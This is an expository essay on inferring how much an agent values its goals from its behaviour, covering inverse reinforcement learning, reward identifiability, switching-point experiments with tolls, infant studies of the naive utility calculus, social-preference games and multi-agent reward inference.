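A goal can also be valuable for what it makes possible later. Suppose reaching A is worth 11 to the robot. It may gain all 11 on arrival, or it may gain 1 on arrival and 10 from a later roof inspection that needs the battery stored at A. The trip to A looks the same either way, and the total is enough to predict the next trip. But if someone cancels the roof inspection, the robot will still go to A only if it gains all 11 on arrival.

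Patience matters because distant goals take longer to reach. Suppose B is worth 10. A robot that cares equally about the present and the future will choose A if A is worth at least 14. If it instead discounts both costs and rewards by 10 per cent per step, A has to be worth about 20.5. An observer who overestimates the robot's patience will therefore underestimate how much it values A.

People's patience is often less regular than that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with three successive stages: buying a gym membership, worth −1, exercising, worth −16, and getting the resulting benefit, worth 30. The person discounts *hyperbolically*, here giving full weight to what happens now, half weight to what happens one stage later, and a third to what happens two stages later. Before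 buying, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

Someone who values fitness at 30 but expects not to use the gym won't buy a membership. Neither will a perfectly patient person who values fitness at only 10. An observer who sees a person walk past the gym can't tell whether they value fitness at 30 or 10.

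### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

More data of the same kind would settle some of these questions but not others. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Rewards generally aren't identifiable, and one reason is that there are more unknowns than behaviour can determine. In a world with 11 positions and two possible moves, like the corridor, complete knowledge of an actor's behaviour consists of 11 numbers, the probability of going left from each position. The patience, rewards and beliefs that might lie behind that behaviour come to 254 numbers, by the counting method in Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

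Even an observer who knows the actor's patience, β and surroundings can't fully work out its rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) showed that only two kinds of change to the reward function, alone or together, leave a noisily rational actor's behaviour the same.

One of them is *potential shaping*. The observer assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state *s*, and for every move from *s* to *s′* adds

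$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where γ is the weight that the actor gives to the next step compared with the present one. Along any route, what one move adds the next move takes away, so the total changes only by an amount that depends on where the route starts. All the options open to the actor at that point gain or lose equally, and its choice stays the same.

The corridor shows how much this can change. Suppose there is no discounting, and reaching A is worth 20 and reaching B is worth 10. We then add 2 for every step left, subtract 2 for every step right, and compensate by lowering the value of reaching A by 14, to 6, and raising the value of reaching B by 6, to 16.

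| | Original rewards | Changed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Each step left** | −1 | +1 |
| **Each step right** | −1 | −3 |
| **Reaching A** | 20 | 6 |
| **Reaching B** | 10 | 16 |
| **Whole trip to A** | 13 | 13 |
| **Whole trip to B** | 7 | 7 |

A is worth twice as much as B under the original rewards, but under the changed ones B is worth more than twice as much as A, and the robot goes left because moving left is itself rewarded. The two robots behave identically from every position in the corridor, so watching them there cannot show which robot has which rewards.

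The two robots behave differently in a new situation. If a cart can take them to A for free, the first robot accepts the ride, because 20 is better than 13, but the second prefers to walk.

In the corridor, the observer can avoid this problem because each step is assumed to reduce the robot's total reward by 1. This assumption rules out the changed rewards and makes the *difference* between the depots' values identifiable. But if the robot has to go to one of the depots, adding the same amount to both values still doesn't change its behaviour.

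The other change concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a move gets the robot through a sticking door half the time. A reward of 4 for getting through and 0 for failing has the same average as a reward of 2 either way, so the robot acts the same under both. If someone repairs the door, the average becomes 4 in the first case and stays at 2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds of different results have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward at all. (This ambiguity exists only if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, and not just on the action itself.)

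If an actor never makes mistakes, its values are even harder to infer, because they could change in any way that keeps the same action best in each situation without affecting its behaviour. A slightly unreliable actor therefore reveals more. An unerring robot goes to A every time whether A is worth 7 more or 10 more, while a noisy one with β = 1 mistakenly goes to B on about one trip in 21 in the first case and one in 400 in the second. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people comparing pairs of behaviours, and warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If the robot's rare trips to B have some other cause, such as a blocked corridor, the observer will misjudge how much the robot values A.

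Economists encountered this problem earlier when estimating preferences from people's choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the central result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. A common remedy is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation is known, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. An observer who also knows the actor's patience and beliefs can then calculate all the other rewards. But as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, this convention selects one reward function from a set that fits the behaviour equally well. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly and causes errors only in predictions about changed circumstances.

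This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict what the actor will do next in the same surroundings, because any reward function in the set will do. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Recommending a good route requires predicting which routes people would choose, but it doesn't require measuring how much they truly value scenery.

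The ambiguity does matter to an observer who wants to help someone act more patiently than they do. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a very wide range of environments, this is impossible from behaviour alone. Even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts the near future, there are always two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in that person and call for different behaviour from someone who discounts it differently. An assistant that wants to do what the gym member would have wanted with more patience can't work out what that is just by watching. (The proof covers tasks that always end within a limited number of steps.)

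### Preferences or planning flaws?

All these results assume that the observer knows how the actor turns its preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an actor into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, including the actor's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

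Without further assumptions, any reward function fits. Pick whatever preferences you like, and there is a planner that turns them into the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores its preferences and behaves that way regardless. Here are four explanations for a robot that walks to A:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It walks to A whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the most rewarding next move |
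| To avoid making exactly the moves it makes | It takes the least rewarding next move |
| To keep away from A | It chooses the worst plan for getting what it wants |

More observation can't help, because each explanation predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly in every situation. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the earlier ones, some of which can be reduced by watching the actor in different surroundings. It could cause serious problems for a program that acts on a person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if the program can't rule out any reward function, any course of action it chooses might be at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

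Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help the observer choose among these explanations, and may even make things worse. This is surprising, because most people will find the explanations silly and feel that the observer should choose the simplest one, as scientists routinely do when several theories fit the data.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If an explanation fits, applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so the explanation cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three explanations in the table are barely more complex than the behaviour, because a few lines of code can construct each of them from a description of what the robot does. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible.

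The last explanation reverses the sensible one by putting a minus sign in front of both the robot's true preferences and its true planner. The minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program gets only very slightly longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the robot is good at getting what it wants or equally good at getting the opposite.

These steps can be proved if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The condition is needed because someone could always design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The further claim, that the true explanation of a *human* is much more complex than the silly ones, is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that describing someone's biases takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social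 security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so a sensible account of someone's preferences must contain information that isn't in their behaviour.

The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the sensible explanation and its mirror image are about equally simple, we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

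The problem also comes up in less extreme, everyday cases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Most observers would conclude that the student underestimated the work. But an observer who thinks the student is merely impulsive might conclude that they enjoy writing late into the night. A program that believed this and tried to help might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

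### What a few extra assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them.

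Goal recognisers already make such an assumption when they treat the actor as noisily rational, which excludes every silly explanation in the table. The argument therefore shows that an observer can't avoid assumptions by watching for longer, not that inferring preferences is impossible. It doesn't establish how strong the assumptions have to be.

Shah and colleagues tested some fairly weak assumptions. They assumed that an actor plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough on its own, because an actor who always chooses the worst plan is also consistent. So they also assumed either that the actor is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the actor wants in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the actor's planning and used it to infer rewards from behaviour.

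The simulated actors moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Their faults included short-sightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting. To score each method, Shah and colleagues had a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it collected. The table gives averages over 12 types of actor.

| What the method assumes | Share of maximum reward |
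|---|---|
| Consistent planning only | 3% |
| The actor is optimal | 67% |
| The actor is noisily rational | 80% |
| Consistent planning, close to optimal | 86% |
| Consistent planning, some rewards known | 90% |

The jump from 3 to 86 per cent comes from one added assumption, which the method applied just by training the network on an optimal planner before showing it the real actor. This is good evidence that a modest assumption can provide most of what the inference needs. The method still loses some reward, though, because the network only approximates planning. When the actor was optimal, an exact model of an optimal planner collected 98 per cent of the reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. But the exact model collected only 9 per cent when the actor was noisy.

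These scores are limited evidence that a method can infer value. As Shah and colleagues point out, a planner can do nearly as well as possible on these grids if it knows where the best square is, because it can go there and stay. A method could therefore score highly by finding the actor's favourite goal, without learning how much better that goal is than the second-best. The experiment shows that extra assumptions can make it possible to infer what an actor wants, but it doesn't test how well they help to infer how much the actor wants it.

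Known biases can help with that second question. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that irrational behaviour, correctly modelled, carries extra information about what someone wants. In the gym example, assume the observer knows the costs, and knows that the person discounts hyperbolically and doesn't expect their preferences to change. The person will buy the membership only if the benefit of exercise is worth more than 27, and will go home without exercising only if it is worth less than 32. Someone who buys a membership and never uses it has therefore revealed that the benefit is worth between 27 and 32 to them. A perfectly patient person would have revealed only whether it was worth more or less than 17.

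An observer who wrongly assumed that the gym member was patient would have no good explanation for the wasted membership, and might conclude that the member enjoys owning one for its own sake. *Human irrationality* finds that wrongly assuming rationality can leave an observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the estimated reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this for the standard models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

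An observer can sometimes use common sense to fill in the value an agent places on an outcome. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set out to infer what servers believe about their chances when they serve in different directions. In most settings, researchers could not separate beliefs from preferences. In tennis, they could reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game, so they could fix the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they could then infer those beliefs from the serves.

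Looking inside the actor can also provide information that behaviour doesn't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have them. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he does have them. She makes the same move in both cases, although her preferences are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and check whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But this works only if the observer is right about what the parts of the program represent, and a human brain has no labels showing what its parts represent.

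## Evidence that reveals how much a goal is worth

An observer learns very little about what depot A is worth to the robot by watching it make the same trip repeatedly, and much more by changing the cost of the trip. Suppose the observer puts a toll gate in front of A and gradually raises the toll. At some point the robot gives up on A and goes to B. The toll at which it switches is the *switching point*, and it measures how much more A is worth to the robot than B.

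### Raising the price

Say A is worth 20 to the robot and B is worth 10. With no toll, the robot gains 20 − 7 = 13 by going to A and 10 − 3 = 7 by going to B, so it chooses A. A toll of 6 makes the two trips equally good, and any higher toll sends the robot to B. At the switching point, A costs 13 in total and B costs 3. The difference in cost is 10, the same as the difference in value:

$$V_A - V_B = c_A^{*} - c_B$$

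Here *c_A*\* is the total cost of A at the switching point. The observer could instead leave A unchanged and offer the robot a bonus for going to B, and the robot would switch at the same value of 6. The payment that would persuade Column to change problems in the assurance game was also a switching point.

If the robot never makes mistakes, the observer can find the switching point quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible tolls. If the switching point is between 0 and 128, the observer tries a toll of 64 first, then 32 or 96, and knows it to within 1 after seven trips. Choices near the switching point are informative because different values lead to different choices there. Without a toll, the observer needed 931 trips for the evidence to favour a difference of 100 over a difference of 10 by 10 to 1. With a toll of 50 on A, a single trip is enough, because the robot almost certainly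 pays if the difference is 100 and almost certainly doesn't if it is 10.

A noisily rational robot switches gradually. Its probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\{-\beta[(V_A - V_B) - (c_A - c_B)]\}}$$

and the switching point is the cost at which it chooses each depot half the time. The sharpness of the switch gives β. As the toll rises, the robot goes from choosing A 73 per cent of the time to choosing it 27 per cent of the time over a range of 2/β. In the example above, that happens between tolls of 5 and 7 if β = 1, and between tolls of 2 and 10 if β = 0.25.

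This separates β from the difference in value, which choices at a single price cannot do. Tolls tell apart four robots that choose A equally often without one:

| β | How much more A is worth than B | Trips to A, no toll | Toll of 2 | Toll of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 95% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 7 | 95% | 73% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 95% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 104 | 95% | 95% | 92% |

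The procedure assumes that the robot's values and β stay the same while the toll changes, and that the robot knows the toll before it sets off. It also assumes that the robot doesn't choose in order to influence the next toll, as an actor might if it knew what the observer was doing.

### Why the actor needs the option of doing nothing

If a robot must go to one of the depots, its choices reveal only the difference between the values it places on them. To find out how much it values A by itself, the observer has to let it stay where it is. If B is closed and the robot neither gains nor loses anything by staying, it will pay up to 20 for A, so it stops going when the toll passes 13.

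Staying put may also have value to the robot. If it can use the time to recharge, and recharging is worth 2 to it, it will stop going to A at a toll of 11. An observer who overlooked the recharging would estimate A's value to the robot at 18. The switching point therefore always measures a goal's value relative to the actor's best alternative. Doing nothing is a useful comparison only because its value is often easier to guess.

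Once the actor can refuse, each choice also sets a limit. If it accepts a price, the goal is worth at least that much to it, and if it refuses, the goal is worth less. (With a noisy actor, both limits are only probable.)

### Whose costs?

The units of the switching point depend on how the observer measures what an agent spends to reach its goal. Suppose two robots both stop going to A once the trip takes more than 20 steps, but one has a worn wheel and uses three times as much charge per step. They value A equally if the observer measures in steps, but the robot with the worn wheel values it three times as much if the observer measures in charge. The observer can use either measure to predict when each robot will give up, but can't tell which robot wants A more without knowing how much a step or a unit of charge matters to each of them. The same problem arises with people, since a toll that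 keeps one driver off a bridge may be too small for another to notice.

Even young children seem to allow for such differences. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds met one puppet who liked crackers more than cookies and another who liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one who preferred crackers, although neither had tried. A puppet who likes both equally has no reason to climb, but one who prefers crackers and still leaves them probably finds climbing hard.

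### The naive utility calculus

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people, from infancy onwards, assume that others choose whatever brings them the most reward for the least cost. They call this assumption the *naive utility calculus*:

$$\text{utility} = \text{reward} - \text{cost}$$

People can use it to predict what someone will do, or to work out the rewards and costs behind what someone did. It is a theory about how people *interpret* behaviour, so it could be right even though people often fail to maximise anything. Similarly, our everyday sense of how objects move is wrong in places but still accurate enough for us to catch a ball.

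Any behaviour can be explained by more than one combination of rewards and costs, because an agent may enjoy the action itself. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails. Someone who saw a robot walk left to A would therefore infer at first that it wanted to reach A, not that it enjoyed walking left.

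Another experiment with five-year-olds resembles the switching-point procedure with only two levels of effort. A puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said that it preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack once, so they weren't simply counting choices. The two choices also limit how strong the preference could be, since the puppet didn't like crackers enough to make the longer trip for them.

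A choice is weaker evidence of value if the actor doesn't know what it is getting. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets who both picked a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children correctly identified it as the one who had never seen these fruits before. That puppet's choice had revealed its expectations of the rambutan, which turned out to be wrong.

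Toddlers also seem to infer how much someone values helping from a refusal to help. In the experiments behind *Not So Innocent*, two-year-olds watched one puppet get a toy to play music on the first attempt and another succeed only after several. They preferred to play with the more competent puppet and judged it nicer. When both puppets then refused to help a parent work the toy, the toddlers still preferred to play with the competent puppet but now judged the less competent one nicer. This makes sense if they were considering how much effort helping would take each puppet. Suppose it would take the competent puppet 1 unit of effort and the less competent one 5. The competent puppet's refusal shows that it values helping at less than 1 unit, while the less competent puppet might value it at 4 and still refuse.

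### What ten-month-olds expect

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test with infants. In the first of three experiments, infants watched an animated character approach two others, one at a time. Each time, a barrier fell in its way. The character jumped a low barrier for one target but turned back at a medium one, while for the other target it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one.

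This is a small switching-point procedure in which the character can also do nothing. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the second is worth between 2 and 3. The character reached the two targets equally often, refused them equally often, and took the same time over every jump, so an infant who only counted or timed the visits would have had no reason to expect the character to prefer either target.

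The barriers then disappeared and the character stood midway between the two targets. The infants looked longer when it chose the target it valued less. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so this suggests they had worked out which target the character valued more.

A higher jump also covers more distance at a higher speed, and infants might have been responding to that instead of effort. The second experiment therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness. That still left the possibility that infants expect characters to climb higher for things they like, so the third experiment used gaps in the floor, which the character had to jump across. Infants first saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter. Here is how long they looked on average in each case:

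| What varied | Infants | Character chooses the target it paid less for | Character chooses the target it paid more for | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Steepness of ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Width of gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s | 0.42 |

The difference was statistically significant in every experiment. Liu and colleagues predicted its direction before the second and third experiments but not before the first, and they registered the plan for the third in advance. They used one-sided tests for the last two, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.018, and both results would also pass a two-sided test at the usual threshold. The samples are small and the effects moderate, so the consistent result across three quite different kinds of obstacle is more persuasive than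 any single experiment.

Liu and colleagues also compared computer models of what infants were doing. Only a model that combined rewards and costs as general quantities could account for both these results and those of several earlier studies. The other models used only costs, only rewards, or particular visual cues.

The experiments show that infants can rank an agent's goals by value, but not that they have any idea how much more one goal is worth than another. The test involved a choice between goals that took equal effort to reach, so even a tiny difference in value would determine the choice. The experiments also leave open whether infants consider drawbacks other than physical effort, such as mental effort or risk. A follow-up by Liu (2022) varied the danger of an action instead of its effort.

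### Where infants' expectations may stop

If infants use the whole calculus, they should also be able to predict choices in new situations. *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments, each with 24 ten-month-olds, and found no evidence that infants made such predictions.

In one experiment, infants watched a character repeatedly choose one kind of fruit over another, such as a banana over a strawberry. The character then chose between one banana and three. If infants assumed that more of a good thing is better, they should have looked longer when it chose one. Instead, they looked longer when it chose three (19.3 seconds versus 15.0), perhaps because seeing three bananas together was new to them.

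The other two experiments offered the character identical bananas behind a high wall and a low one. Infants should have been surprised when it chose the harder jump. In the first experiment, they looked slightly longer at the high jump (29.9 seconds against 27.1), but only 14 of the 24 infants showed this pattern. Schlingloff and colleagues suspected that sound effects were drawing the infants' attention back to the screen, so they repeated the experiment without them. This time infants looked longer at the low jump (25.5 seconds against 21.0). Neither difference was significant, and the two experiments together showed no effect.

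One explanation is that infants can infer the value of a goal from the effort an agent makes to reach it, but can't yet compare two options and predict which the agent will choose. However, the infants in Liu and colleagues' experiments did expect the character to choose one target over the other, though only after seeing what each was worth to it. Another explanation is that infants applied the calculus too readily. They had seen the character jump the high wall for one banana and the low wall for the other, so they may have concluded that it valued the banana behind the high wall more. In that case, seeing it jump the high wall again would not surprise them. Schlingloff and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it makes their wall experiments weaker evidence against the theory than they first appear.

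Older infants may do better. Schlingloff and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which 16-month-olds expected a person to choose whichever of two identical objects took fewer steps to reach. So there is decent evidence that ten-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they make to reach it, but much less evidence that ten-month-olds have the complete theory.

### How much people care about each other

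The same approach can measure motives that are harder to see than a preference for crackers. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, study a game in which one person, the chooser, picks between two ways of giving points to themselves and another player, who has no say. In the simplest version of their model, the chooser is noisily rational and maximises

$$U = w_{\text{self}} \times \text{own points} + w_{\text{other}} \times \text{other's points}$$

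The observer starts with a prior over the two weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

The switching point here is the most points a chooser will give up for each point the other player gains. Suppose *w*_self is 1. A chooser who makes few errors will give up 2 points so that the other player gains 4 only if *w*_other is above 0.5, and will give up 4 so that the other gains 2 only if it is above 2. Many choices reveal much less. A selfish chooser and one who cares equally about both players will both accept an option that gives the chooser 2 more points and the other player 4 more. To tell them apart, the observer needs a choice in which helping the other player means giving up points.

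Stanley and colleagues first asked whether people make this inference gradually. Eighty-three people watched four computer-controlled characters with different motives and predicted their next choices. The Bayesian model fitted these predictions much better than models that left out either new evidence or earlier beliefs. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models in which the observer sorts people into a few types, such as "selfish" and "competitive". People therefore seem to treat others' motives as matters of degree, at least when they can watch the same individual many times.

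With this method, inferring more motives requires more choices or gives rougher estimates. In simulations with the two-weight model, the correlation between true and inferred concern for the other player reached 0.89 after 24 choices. It was above 0.92 for the most consistent choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic. The model that best fitted real choices has seven quantities. It adds a dislike of being behind ("envy"), a dislike of being ahead ("guilt"), and three numbers for how fast each concern grows with the points at stake. With 60 choices per simulated person, the correlation was 0.86 for concern for the other player, 0.71 for envy, 0.60 for guilt, and as low as 0.37 for the growth rates.

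The choices also have to be varied enough. If the total is always 6 points, moving from a 5–1 split to a 4–2 split helps the other player and narrows the gap at the same time, so the observer can't tell generosity from a taste for equality. A choice between 3 points each and 3 for the chooser with 5 for the other player does separate them. Someone who simply wants the other player to do well will take the second option, while someone who only minds being behind will take the first. Stanley and colleagues drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. (A few are useless, such as a choice between 3 points each and 3 points each.)

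Someone who puts larger weights on their own and another person's points, but chooses more noisily, makes much the same choices as someone with smaller weights and less noise. The choices therefore reveal only an exchange rate, meaning how many of their own points someone would give up for one of the other person's.

That exchange rate can be hard to summarise because it depends on the method of averaging. In a second experiment, in which 73 students played with one another, Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own points about nine times as heavily as the other player's. But this figure comes from only 30 of the students, after excluding those with negative weights, and it is an average of ratios, so a few people with almost no concern for others can raise it greatly. The same 30 students placed on average 75.5 per cent of their combined weight on themselves, a ratio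 of about three to one. The students also met the same partners repeatedly, so some of their generosity may have been an attempt to earn better treatment later.

### Learning what someone weighs in a decision

A person choosing a route may weigh travel time, fuel use and comfort against one another. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to infer the weights behind such choices. They use "values" to mean broad principles like sustainability and efficiency, and "value system" to mean the weight a person gives to each.

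In one example, a route through the city centre takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 units of fuel, while a highway route takes 2.1 units of time and uses 1.2 units of fuel. For a driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel, the weighted total is 2 × 1.8 + 2.0 = 5.6 through the centre and 2 × 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.4 by highway. This driver takes the highway, even though it is slower and time matters more to them than fuel. They would switch to the centre if time mattered more than about 2.67 times as much as fuel, so this one choice shows only that their weight on time is below that limit. Choices between other pairs of routes would set other limits.

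The method first learns how well any course of action serves each principle, using pairs of examples in which someone has rated how much better one is than the other by that principle alone. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on those principles that best explain what a particular person does.

Both tests used simulated people. In one, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at any risk, and the method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, and the estimates were less accurate. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet its estimates reproduced the driver's routes perfectly.

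Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads that save time on this network also tend to save fuel. Drivers therefore rarely have to give up one for the other, and without that trade-off there is no switching point to observe. Another reason may be that the simulated drivers never made mistakes, while the firefighters were noisily rational, so their choices revealed more.

The wrong weights still correctly predicted, 95 per cent of the time, which of two random routes this driver would prefer. That may be accurate enough for recommending routes in the same city. The error would matter if a new road saved time but used a lot of fuel, because the weights wrongly imply that this driver cares about fuel.

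These tests were also generous to the method. It had 7,000 to 10,000 rated comparisons for each principle, and it learned the weights from each simulated person's exact decision rule instead of a limited sample of trips. It also has to assume that:

- somebody has already listed the relevant principles;
- everyone understands them in roughly the same way;
- people add them up with fixed weights, none of them negative;
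- other motives only break ties.

The last assumption is hard for real drivers to meet, since they may be late for work or avoiding a street where they once had an accident. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues plan to look for real data to test the method under harder conditions.

### Inferring values from other values

Nobody can run a switching-point experiment on everything a person cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show this preference, but we can confidently attribute it to a stranger because we know that people want to avoid pain and injury and that scorpions sting.

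De Font-Reaulx argues that many human values are connected in this way. We value some outcomes for their own sake and many others because we expect them to lead to something else we value. If so, an observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can work out others without seeing any relevant behaviour. The value of an outcome *o* is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r*(*o*) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake, and the impact on each further outcome *x* is the change in its probability multiplied by what is at stake:

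$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)] \times [V(x) - V(\neg x)]$$

The probabilities are the person's own, and they must reflect what the person thinks *o* would cause, not what it merely tends to accompany.

Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu, and she believes it raises her chance of staying well from 80 to 95 per cent. If staying well is worth 100 more to her than having flu, the vaccine is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. An observer can also work backwards. If she would queue for at most 15 minutes to get the vaccine, avoiding flu is worth 15 / 0.15 = 100 minutes of queuing to her.

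That calculation is very sensitive to what Miriam believes. If she thinks the vaccine improves her chances by only 3 percentage points, the same 15 minutes implies that avoiding flu is worth 500 minutes to her. If she is also getting vaccinated to please her employer, the observer has to subtract the value she places on that first. So the observer needs to have measured at least a few values in some other way, and needs a good account of what the person thinks causes what.

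De Font-Reaulx is right that this structure makes people's values more predictable than a long list of unrelated likes and dislikes would be. But the examples mostly concern whether someone wants an outcome, which is much easier to infer than how much they want it. We can be sure that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom but have little idea whether they would pay £20 or £2,000 to have it removed. De Font-Reaulx also offers no experiment to support the argument, and doesn't settle what an assistant should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

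The two approaches work well together when the observer can vary how much the robot must give up to reach a goal. Suppose the robot can stay put without giving anything up, and the most it will give up to reach depot A falls from 11 units to 1 when someone cancels the roof inspection. The observer then knows that 10 units of A's value came from the inspection.

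## Estimating value when agents respond to one another

The switching-point procedure works only if nobody but the actor responds when the observer changes a price. Suppose depot A is worth 20 to the robot and depot B 10, and the observer offers a growing bonus for going to B. If no other robot is around, the robot switches to B once the bonus passes 6. But suppose any bonus above 3 also attracts a second robot, which reaches B first and takes the only charger. The first robot would then get only the bonus at B, so it keeps going to A until the bonus passes 16. An observer who doesn't know about the second robot will conclude that A is worth 20 more than B, which is twice the true difference.

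An observer who ignores what an agent expects others to do can misjudge its values, even when the effort needed to reach each goal stays the same. Suppose depots A and B are each worth 10 to a robot and have one charger each. The robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a faster robot is heading for B and a 10 per cent chance that it is heading for A. After subtracting 7 for the walk to A and 3 for the shorter walk to B, the robot expects an average of 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 from A and 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2 from B. It walks to A, and an observer who considers only distance wrongly infers that A is worth at least 4 more than B. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to know what the robot expected. If the second robot is also trying to predict the first, those expectations depend on what both robots want.

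### Different rewards, same behaviour

Game theorists usually handle this circularity by assuming that the agents have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that an observer learns little about the agents' rewards from seeing one equilibrium.

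In their example, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare, and the observer sees both hunt stag. If this is an equilibrium, each hunter does at least as well with stag as with hare *when the other hunts stag*. The observer learns nothing about what either would gain if the other hunted hare, because that never happened. All three of these games therefore fit what the observer saw. The numbers are the first hunter's payoffs. The second hunter's payoffs mirror them in the first and third games and equal them in the second.

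| First hunter | Second hunter | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | **Stag** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Hare** | **Stag** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Stag** | **Hare** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Hare** | **Hare** | 1 | −1 | −10 |

The games differ in what the first hunter would do if the second switched to hare. In game 1, the first hunter would switch too, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. In games 2 and 3, the first hunter would keep hunting stag. Game 3 also has equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals. The payoff for a shared stag in game 1 could be 300 instead of 3 without changing what the observer saw.

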